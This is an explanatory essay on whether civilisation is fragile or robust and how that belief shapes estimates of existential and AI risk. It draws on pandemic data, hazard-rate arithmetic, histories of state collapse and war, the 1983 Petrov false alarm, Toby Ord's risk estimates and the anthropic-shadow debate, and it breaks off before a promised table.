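# Beliefs about how fragile the world is, and how they shape views on AI risk

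## What does it mean to call the world fragile?

People with a fragile world view believe that large shocks or new dangers could easily destroy human civilisation or damage it permanently, while those with a robust world view believe that civilisation usually absorbs shocks, adapts and recovers. This disagreement appears in debates about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It also affects what people conclude about advanced AI. Someone who thinks the world is fragile may fear AI as one more threat to it, or may want AI soon because they think the world is unsafe without it.

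Both sides can cite the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, lived through it and have since read the same reports. Ana leans towards seeing the world as fragile, and Ben leans towards seeing it as robust.

Ana begins with the deaths from COVID-19. The World Health Organization's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) linked the pandemic to an estimated 22.1 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) between 2020 and 2023, more than three times the official count. The pandemic also reversed a decade of gains in life expectancy. *Lessons from COVID-19*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, recounts that the World Bank had called a future pandemic inevitable and that training exercises in various countries had exposed gaps that governments often left open. It adds that natural pandemics are arguably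 among the global catastrophes for which society is best prepared, which worries Ana most. She also remembers the empty shelves, and the World Economic Forum's *An expert explains* (2021), which compared global supply chains to a house of cards.

Ben looks at what came next. Global life expectancy fell from 73.4 years in 2019 to a low of 71.5 in 2021 (Naharnet, *Life expectancy almost back to pre-Covid levels, says WHO*, 2026). By 2023 it was back to 73.3 (Global Issues, *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says*, 2026). As for the house of cards, Mishra and Spilimbergo note in *Globalization and Resilience* (2022) that world trade was already well above its pre-pandemic projections by the third quarter of 2020. Many of the later shortages came from a surge in demand that suppliers struggled to meet.

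Ben's figures support his view a little less strongly than he would like. Life expectancy is calculated from a single year's death rates, so it recovers once those rates return to normal, however many people have already died. Healthy life expectancy was still 0.4 years below its 2019 level in 2023. Enormous government spending contributed a good deal to the trade rebound, so the rebound is evidence about societies that could afford to respond and chose to.

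Ana and Ben accept all of these numbers. They disagree because she is asking how severe the damage was and he is asking how quickly recovery came.

### Four questions in one word

"Fragile" covers at least four questions, and an answer to one of them settles little about the others.

Someone can believe that civilisation could not withstand a large shock and still worry little, if they think such shocks are rare. The Economist gives the example of a volcanic super-eruption like the one at Yellowstone 630,000 years ago, which covered half the continental United States with ash. Such eruptions are very rare, and another would probably not wipe out the human race, but it could easily end civilisation.

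Whether society absorbs a shock is a separate question, which depends on what follows the first damage. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses "societal fragility" for the potential of smaller damages to spiral into a global catastrophe or extinction. It divides any risk into the dangerous event, the people and things exposed to it, how vulnerable those are, and how people respond, which can make matters worse. In one of its examples, a cyclone destroys the electricity supply and a deadly heatwave then strikes a population with no power. Damage also spiraled in the 2008 financial crisis. Mishra and Spilimbergo recall that observers put its initial size at under $200 billion, and it went on to do several trillion dollars' worth of damage. Economists had underestimated the fragility of finance before that crisis, and in 2020 they overestimated the fragility of trade. Fragility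 can differ between systems, so one person can reasonably call banks fragile and container ports robust.

A society that fails to absorb a shock may still rebuild. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would best withstand various global catastrophes, found none resilient to all of them. It also reports trade-offs between resilience to the immediate impact and to the longer-term consequences. A remote island might escape a pandemic and then run short of medicines and spare parts it cannot make. Kemp and colleagues describe a related problem they call latent risk. A warmer climate, for example, may be manageable in stable times but still stop humanity from recovering after a nuclear war.

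The dangers discussed so far have some precedent, but there may be others, most plausibly from new technology, that nobody has met yet. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds that threats outside human control are extremely unlikely to cause extinction and that there is far more uncertainty about human-made threats. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that humanity mostly learns by trial and error, and that this works only while people still feel the sting of the last error. His argument gives a reason to treat wholly new dangers separately, since people have no earlier errors with them to learn from.

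Covid-19 killed roughly 0.3% of the world's population. It tested how well society absorbs a shock of that size, but not how well it recovers from collapse, because there was no global collapse. Ana and Ben could agree on every fact about the pandemic, and even on how often pandemics come, and still disagree completely about whether humanity would rebuild after losing half its population.

### Extinction, collapse and the terms around them

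Extinction means that no humans remain alive, while collapse means a severe loss of population, production or social order, with or without a later recovery. Scholars define collapse in different ways. *The risk of climate ruin* quotes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", and the geographer Jared Diamond, whose definition also includes a drastic fall in population. By Tainter's definition, an empire can collapse while most of its farmers keep farming. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* instead defines collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security. Anyone who cites a past collapse as evidence of fragility should say which of these happened.

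An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Forecasters have had to replace "never" with numbers because it is hard to work with. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts in 2023 to argue about AI. They counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (around a hundredth of its 2022 level), or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years without a break. Most people who say they expect civilisation to collapse surely have something milder in mind, and some of the apparent disagreement about existential catastrophe comes from such differences in definition.

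*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts permanent human disempowerment as a third kind of existential outcome, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. It argues that a death toll cannot measure severity under this wider definition, since people might lose all influence over their future and go on living. Kemp and colleagues find the phrase "long-term human potential" too ambiguous for scientific work, because its meaning depends on what one values. They prefer thresholds, either a loss of 10% of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, or a loss of 25%. They admit that these figures are partly arbitrary. Covid-19's death toll was less than one-thirtieth of the lower threshold.

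A tail risk is a very unlikely but extremely bad outcome, named after the thin far end of a probability curve. Tail risks matter because a policy can improve the likely outcome while making the tail worse. Kemp and colleagues give the example of spraying aerosols into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The typical result might be better than the warming it offsets. But if something interrupted the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly, and that could be worse than never having started.

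A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, their base rate is about 1% a year. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing the particular evidence for it. Base rates often make good priors, but an event that has never happened has no past cases to count, so people have to draw on theory, analogy or temperament.

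Two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about how fragile the world is, because they started with different priors. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that a shock ten times the size of Covid-19 would cause a global collapse, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Both agree that the quick rebound after 2020 was twice as likely if this claim is false as if it is true. Ana's odds on the claim should then fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67%, and Ben's from 1:9 to 1:18, or about 5%. Both have updated correctly towards the view that the world is robust, but they are still about 60 percentage points apart.

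### Background risk, AI risk and attitudes to risk

Background risk is the chance of existential catastrophe from everything except advanced AI, including nuclear war, engineered pathogens, asteroids, and causes nobody has thought of. Ana puts it at 20% per century and Ben at 0.1%. Because these estimates exclude AI, Ana could consistently think AI is harmless, and Ben could consistently think it is deadly.

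Published estimates often merge the two. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, with AI included. *how close is humanity to edge* (2020), a blog post quoting the New Yorker, reports that he gives one in ten for AI alone and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Taking AI out of the total leaves a background risk of about 7%, roughly a third of Ana's figure and seventy times Ben's. Ord has a reputation for gloom about humanity's prospects, but more than half of his total comes from AI.

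An estimate of danger also differs from a felt sense of danger. Psychologists use the term "primal world beliefs" for very general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe or dangerous, stable or fragile. Such a belief can affect a person's mood even if they never estimate a probability. Someone may lie awake worrying about nuclear war yet put the chance that it causes human extinction at one in ten thousand, while someone else may put it at 20% and feel little distress.

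Dislike of risk is different again, and concerns how much a person would give up to avoid a danger of a given size. In the project that Rosenberg and colleagues ran, the sceptical group, made up mostly of superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions), ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group ended at 20%. (The resemblance to Ben's and Ana's figures is a coincidence, since theirs exclude AI.) Several sceptics still took small risks seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. These remarks came from individuals and don't measure the whole group's views, but they show that a low estimate need not mean indifference. Simple arithmetic supports their concern, since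 a one in a thousand chance that all eight billion people die amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives.

### From a yearly chance to a longer one

Estimates of risk per century are hard to apply to decisions about the next five or ten years. Those decisions require the hazard rate, *h*, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *h*. If the hazard rate stays the same, the chance of surviving both that year and the next is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

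Ana's 20% a century means an 80% chance of surviving 100 years, so (1 − *h*)^100 = 0.8. Solving for *h* gives about 0.22% a year. One cannot simply divide 20% by 100, because a catastrophe in year 30 removes the chance of one in year 70. For Ben the correction is negligible, and his rate is about 0.001% a year. Over longer spans the two rates lead to very different futures:

| Years | Ana's chance of survival | Ben's chance of survival |
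|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 99% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 5 billion | 90% |

Ana and Ben would both think the world very likely to survive a decade, so ten years without a catastrophe would be little evidence of which of them is right. Over ten thousand years, however, Ana's rate makes catastrophe almost certain. Since humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years, she cannot believe that the rate has always been this high. She has to think that the present is unusually dangerous and, if she hopes for a long future, that the danger will pass. The formula can allow for a changing rate by multiplying together each year's chance of survival instead of raising a single number to a power.

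Ana's and Ben's estimates can differ by a factor of 200 even if they agree on how likely a large shock is. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance this century of a shock far larger than Covid-19. Ana believes such a shock would have a 50% chance of bringing down global civilisation, and that 40% of such collapses would be permanent. That gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%, and she adds roughly another 10% for dangers nobody has met yet. Ben puts the chance of collapse at 5% and the chance that it would be permanent at 2%, which gives 0.05%, and he adds another 0.05% for unknown dangers. If Ben persuaded Ana that only 2% of collapses would be permanent, but changed none of her other views, her 10% would drop to 0.5% and her estimate for unknown dangers would stay the same.

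## What does history show about how often civilisation fails?

Neither human extinction nor a global collapse has ever happened, so anyone who wants a base rate has to estimate it from related records, such as how long our species has lasted, how often individual states have fallen or how often wars have killed millions. None of these records exactly matches the question Ana and Ben are arguing about.

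### How high could natural risk be?

Humanity's survival is the longest record available. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could plausibly be. These causes include asteroids, volcanic eruptions and any other dangers that early humans also faced, even ones nobody has identified. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been high, they would probably not have survived that long.

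The working uses the same survival formula as before. If the hazard rate were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be (13,999/14,000)^200,000, or about one in a million. (The unrounded rate is nearer 1 in 14,500.) Lower rates make the long survival less surprising:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Risk per century | Chance of lasting 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | about 1 in a million |
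| 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | about 8 in 10 |

The last column gives the chance of survival at each rate, not the chance that the rate is correct. In the middle row, survival has a 10% chance if the risk is 1 in 87,000. That is about ten times less likely than under a negligible rate, so the evidence counts ten to one against 1 in 87,000. A person still has to combine that with a prior, as Ana and Ben did with the rebound from Covid-19. The evidence counts about a million to one against a rate of 1 in 14,000, which would overwhelm almost any prior.

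The result fits other evidence. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth only about once in six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, occurring every 17,000 years by one estimate, so modern humans have lived through about a dozen. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether the record is biased because only survivors can examine it, and judged that the bias is probably small.

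Ana's hazard rate is far too high to come from natural causes, and they can't account for most of Ben's either. His rate of 0.001% a year, or 1 in 100,000, gives a 14% chance of surviving 200,000 years but only about a one in 500 million chance of surviving the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared. Based on that longer record, the natural rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. If Ana and Ben both accept this estimate, they agree that natural extinction is a small part of background risk. They still disagree about how dangerous humans have made the world and whether a collapse could be permanent. The survival of hunter-gatherers, who had no cities, is little help in settling this.

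The bound doesn't limit the risk from human inventions, because it applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Modern conditions can also worsen natural hazards, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. Applied to 81 years instead of 200,000, the formula gives a one in ten chance of surviving even a hazard rate of 2.8% a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If we assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, his lower figure implies a risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. Human-made risk could therefore exceed natural risk even if a nuclear war were very unlikely to cause extinction.

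### How states fell and what came back

Enough states have failed for researchers to study how the risk changes with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that premodern states' risk of ending rose steeply over roughly their first two centuries and then levelled off. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the sample covered 324 states over five thousand years, and the pattern was similar in Europe, the Americas and China. The researchers suspect that damaged land, growing inequality or rulers who extract too much gradually weaken states, until a drought or an invasion that a younger state would have survived brings them down.

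Not all studies find that states become more likely to fail as they age. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, used data from Luke Kemp, a co-author of the study by Scheffer and colleagues, and found that agrarian civilisations face about the same risk of failing however old they are. Gaps in the record could explain some of the disagreement. Short-lived states leave fewer traces, so historians probably miss many of them, which would make young states look safer than they were.

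According to Kirkus Reviews, Kemp's 2025 book on collapse, *Goliath's Curse*, puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and of the largest states at only 155. An average of 326 years implies roughly a 0.3% chance of ending each year, or 26% a century. Ana put the chance of a global collapse this century at 25%. She could defend that estimate by treating today's connected world as one more state, and using the average for the largest states would raise it to nearly 50%.

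Ben would reply that many of these endings were not disasters. CSER warns users of Kemp's dataset that it records when states ended, and that not every ending was a collapse. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates Old World history. About 30% of its simulated states broke down from internal causes, as growing populations produced more would-be elites than there were positions for them. Growing neighbours annexed the rest. All of the largest simulated empires broke down from within, which gives Ana some support. But annexation might have changed little for a farmer beyond who collected the taxes, and Kemp himself thinks that Somalia was better off after its dictatorship fell.

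Other episodes were catastrophic by any definition. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. They found that the deadliest relative to world population was the breakdown of China in the Three Kingdoms period, which killed about 19% of the people alive. Figures this old are uncertain. Historians attribute 13 million deaths to China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, but they inferred the loss of population partly from tax censuses, and the count may have fallen partly because the rebellion left fewer officials to take it. The Tang dynasty survived the rebellion and ruled for more than another century.

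The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people within a few years in the fourteenth century. The population did not recover until roughly the sixteenth century, but most kingdoms, universities and churches kept going. Greece fared worse after its palaces burned around 1200 BC, and people there stopped writing for about four centuries. The worst case is the Americas after 1492, where disease, conquest and forced labour may have killed as much as 90% of the population, and the Aztec and Inca states never returned.

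Large and complex societies exist today in all of these places. Ben's view that only 2% of collapses would be permanent fits this record much better than Ana's 40%. But outsiders did much of the rebuilding. The Greeks adapted their new alphabet from the Phoenicians, and in the Americas the conquerors built the new states. After a global collapse there would be no unaffected neighbours to borrow from.

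### From one region to the whole world

How far local failures predict a global one depends mainly on how closely regions are connected. Suppose the world consists of ten regions, each with a 25% chance of collapsing in a given century. If the regions are independent, the chance that all ten collapse in the same century is 0.25^10, or about one in a million. If they are so closely connected that one can't collapse without the others, the chance is 25%. Even an accurate record of how often single states collapsed would not be enough to tell us how connected the regions are.

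For most of history, the world's regions were largely independent of one another. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a conflict in the Middle East could now in principle start a world war. Kemp argues, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Goliath's Curse*, that hunter-gatherer societies could split up and regroup as conditions changed. People in a modern city can't easily do that, because few of them could feed themselves.

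But connection also helps people recover. A country with a failed harvest can import grain, and one laboratory can design a vaccine for the whole world. *Extinction of the human species* notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Global trade can spread a financial crisis to Iceland without making it much easier to kill everyone there. So greater connection raises the chance of a worldwide collapse more clearly than it raises the chance of extinction.

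### Have large wars become rarer?

War is the best-recorded danger, but scholars still disagree about its trend. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined. One chapter covers the Long Peace, the near absence since 1945 of wars between great powers or between developed countries. Nassim Taleb, known for his work on extreme events, called the Long Peace a statistical illusion.

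The record of wars is hard to interpret because war deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most wars are small and a few dominate the total. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) puts the median war between states since 1823 at 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War at 16.6 million. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) illustrates this kind of distribution by imagining an America in which heights follow it but keep their real average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring these people in random order would meet long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that there were no giants left.

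Cirillo and Taleb think that believers in the Long Peace make this mistake. In their data, conflicts that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously, so several decades without one are weak evidence that such wars have become rarer. The average size of past wars is also misleading, because it leaves out wars that could happen but haven't yet. For conflicts above a certain size, with deaths scaled to today's population, they estimated a true average of about 37 million deaths, roughly twice the historical average.

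Clauset tested whether the Long Peace since 1945 could be due to chance. He simulated many alternative histories by keeping the starting dates of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and giving each war a size drawn at random from the real ones. A war was therefore as likely to be large after 1945 as before. The real postwar period had five large wars in 64 years, and 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least that peaceful. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

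If a test needs another century of data to detect a real decline in war, its failure to detect one now is only weak evidence that war hasn't declined. Clauset accepts that a modest change may have occurred, and says only that a dramatic one is unlikely. He also told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might need fewer years of data. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for dates when the statistical pattern of war deaths shifted, and did find some, in the 1830s, around 1910, around 1950 and in 1994. The shift around 1950 could mean that the world became unusually peaceful, or only that an unusually violent forty years had ended.

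The answer also depends on whether one counts deaths or the share of people who died. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no evidence of a decline when it measures wars by their raw death tolls. Clauset objects to dividing by world population because the population has grown so fast that almost any series will then appear to fall. A war that killed a million people would have killed about one in 1,800 of those alive in 1914, but only one in 8,000 today. He is right that dividing by population can make the world falsely appear to be growing more peaceful, but the share who die seems more useful for judging whether civilisation would survive a war.

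In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier article by Taleb, Pinker used a different kind of evidence, pointing to shrinking conscription, lower military spending relative to GDP and the near disappearance of territorial conquest. These facts are better evidence about causes than a count of wars, but some are now out of date. He listed a Russian invasion of Europe among the events he thought had become less likely, and in 2022 Russia launched a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. One war can't refute a claim about probabilities, but Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. It put deaths from all organised violence that year at about 244,600, while *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), which uses the same database, gives more than 255,000. Either figure is around one person in 33,000,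 which is terrible but far below the toll of a world war.

Pinker and Taleb disagree less than their tone suggests. Pinker agrees that war could have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive, and he never claimed that a catastrophic war was impossible. The worst case matters most for Ana and Ben. Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. If nothing has changed since 1823, the chance of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

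The Second World War is also evidence about how large a shock civilisation can survive. It killed around 73 million people, about 3% of the world's population and ten times the share that died from Covid-19. Ana started out thinking that a shock of that size had an 80% chance of causing a global collapse. Since the only one in living memory didn't cause a collapse, she should lower her estimate. But perhaps she shouldn't lower it by much, because the deaths were spread over six years and neither side could destroy the other's cities within hours.

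### A false alarm in 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as launches.

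Ben sees this as a story about safeguards. The Soviet Union had put a human between the satellites and the leadership, and had built radars to check what the satellites reported. For a nuclear strike to happen, Petrov would have had to pass the warning on, his superiors would have had to believe it, and the leadership would have had to order a launch. If each of these three steps had a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of a strike that night was one in a thousand.

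Ana points out that the three steps were not independent. The tension that month made everyone more ready to believe in an attack, and a commander who hears that the duty officer has confirmed a launch is more likely to confirm it too. She puts each step at 50%, which gives about a one in eight chance of all three happening. Petrov's comments to the BBC in 2013 give her some support. He said that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false, and that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. He thought his colleagues would have followed the rules and reported an attack.

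Neither set of numbers comes from data, and we can't tell from the event alone which is right, because the outcome was the same on both accounts. A more useful question is which of the things that prevented a disaster would be there next time. The radar check was part of the design, but someone with Petrov's temperament was on duty only by chance, so Ana has the stronger argument on that point. Nobody can know how much his temperament mattered, because that depends on what his superiors would have done with a different report.

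People tend not to ask this question unprompted. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, tested how people interpret near misses. In one experiment, participants read about a manager who made questionable decisions on an unmanned spacecraft project. The decisions were always the same, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into a serious problem that did no harm only because of good luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants steered a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to keep driving in dangerous weather. Those who had learned that earlier rovers got through such weather unharmed took more risks than those who hadn't, although both groups had the same information about the odds of damage.

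This looks like a bias towards Ben's reading, but near misses can also make people more cautious. In later work with Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, Tinsley and Dillon studied decisions about hazards such as hurricanes. People became less cautious after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that had not happened, and more cautious if the description emphasised how nearly it had. Most accounts of Petrov emphasise how close the disaster came by calling him the man who saved the world. Someone who learned about nuclear risk from such stories may well see the world as more fragile than someone who learned about it from a list of years without a nuclear war.

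### Where Toby Ord puts the risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord breaks his one in six for the next hundred years down by source:

| Source | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural hazards together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
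| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of the total. Even if AI is excluded, nearly all the remaining risk comes from things people have made or might make. Ord meant the numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes. He also rounded them heavily, so the entries don't add up exactly.

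Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war is low despite incidents like Petrov's. He considers a nuclear war quite possible, but he knew of no scientifically established way that one fought with current arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. On this point he is closer to Ben than to Ana, since he expects humanity to survive even a nuclear war.

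In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord reviewed four of these risks and said that none had changed enough for him to change the probability he had given it. He said climate risk had fallen for two reasons. Countries were no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario, which made the world safer. Scientists had also narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which showed that the world had already been safer than people feared.

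Nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States could not be renewed beyond February 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had withdrawn. He found the picture mixed for pandemics and AI. Several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

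The evidence behind these estimates is very uneven. Ord's figure for natural hazards works out at about one in a million a year, close to the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from two million years of survival. No such record exists for engineered pandemics. If Ben replaced Ord's one in 30 for these with one in 3,000, we couldn't rule out his figure using the history of wars, plagues or fallen empires.

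## Is having survived so far evidence of safety?

No historical record could include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Ben takes humanity's survival so far as evidence that the world is robust. Ana points out that people who had survived in a very dangerous world by luck would have the same evidence.

Her worry is about an observation selection effect, a distortion in evidence that arises when only survivors are there to collect it. Thomas (2024) gives an example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. A man looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notices that none had a fatal heart attack in their first hundred years. This is no evidence that the diet is healthy, since he could have found ten such people even if it were quite bad for most. If he had instead picked ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, he would have learned something.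 Philosophers disagree about which of these cases humanity's survival resembles.

### Five crises

Suppose humanity has come through five crises, each of which could have killed everyone. If the world is robust, each crisis carried a 1% chance of extinction, and the chance of surviving all five was 0.99^5, or 0.951. If the world is fragile, each carried a 50% chance, and the chance of surviving all five was 0.5^5, or 0.031. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the probability that the world is fragile at 0.031 / (0.951 + 0.031), or about 3%.

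Ana thinks this update is far too large, and perhaps unwarranted. Anyone who looks back on five crises has survived all five, however dangerous they were. She doesn't see why having survived should change her mind, so she stays at 50%.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) contains the best-known version of Ana's argument and applies it to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. "Anthropic" here means relating to the existence of observers, and the shadow is the set of past events that no observer could find in their own history. In the paper's example, an eruption as large as the one 74,000 years ago has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it.

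Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth over a million years. A volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which one in eleven has had an eruption. If the inhabitants estimated the chance of an eruption from that frequency, they would put it at about 9%, when the true chance is 50%. The error grows with the deadliness of the disaster. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however often volcanoes erupted. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that nobody should trust estimates based on the historical record for disasters that leave no survivors.

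The anthropic shadow, the selection effect that hides catastrophes that would have prevented our existence, is strongest for the recent past. The asteroid that struck 65 million years ago left enough time for humans to evolve afterwards. Life takes tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction, so a much larger impact one million years ago would have left nobody to find the crater. A plot of known craters by size and age does have a gap where the largest recent ones might have been, but very large asteroids are rare in any period, so the gap would probably be there without any selection effect.

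Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, connects the shadow to fragility. He estimates that, because of survival bias, Earth's habitable future might be ten to a hundred times shorter than it looks, which would still leave millions of years. He is more concerned that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an over-inflated balloon. His main example is runaway global warming. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader compared Earth instead to a tank that survived a dozen battles because every shot happened to miss. That tank is no weaker than any other in the next battle. Past luck implies present fragility only if the danger builds up over time, and the danger from asteroids does not.

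### The case against the shadow

The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, who all fire and all miss. The prisoner should strongly suspect that they meant to miss, because even if each marksman missed half the time, all fifty would miss by accident only about once in a quadrillion attempts. His survival needs an explanation even though he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him.

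A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that the prisoner was alive before the shots and had every reason to expect death, whereas Ana was born after most of humanity's dangers had passed and so was never exposed to them.

Thomas responds to this answer by adding a second observer. Jack lives on Earth, where supervolcanoes sometimes erupt and may kill everyone. Jill lives safely on Mars and studies Earth from there. She would have existed even if Earth had died, so she could have observed a dead Earth. For her, Earth's long survival is therefore ordinary evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows all the same facts about Earth's history. The only important thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes. So if Jill should conclude that Earth is fairly safe, Jack should too.

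What, then, is wrong with the calculation that gave 5.5? It is correct as far as it goes, but it leaves out how unlikely a dangerous planet is to survive. Suppose Earth's record covers eleven periods of a million years and contains one eruption, which life survived. As before, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. We can compare a true eruption rate of 1 in 2 per period with a rate of 1 in 11:

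| What happened | Chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 10% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

Ćirković and colleagues drew attention to the middle row, where the record does support a higher rate than the one observed, but the top row more than offsets this. The final odds of 72 to 1 are the same as those from a coin that landed heads once in eleven flips, with no one's survival depending on the result. Thomas compares the mistake to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

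These claims are about belief. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) uses a game of Russian roulette to test whether they also hold for decisions. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. He must now play again, with either gun, and his survival gives him a reason to keep the one he has. At the start of the game, a player who will keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds. A player who will switch has a chance of about one in 1,000, because he is certain to face the dangerous gun once.

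When Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on an online forum, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Will Howard raised a subtler objection in the discussion. He imagined a game in which each player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar, and a red ball means extinction. After many draws, the survivors must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk. No survivor has seen a red ball, so all of them, including those with dangerous jars, will decide that red is rare and take the draw. Howard thought this showed a predictable error. He then simulated the game, found that ordinary updating did give the best strategy, and withdrew the objection. Some survivors do have dangerous jars, but after many draws most have safe ones.

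### Rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Ana could still defend the shadow by adopting a special rule for what to infer from the fact that she exists. The table applies four such rules to the five crises. It assumes that there is only one inhabited world, and that a world which survives all five has the same total population whether it is fragile or robust.

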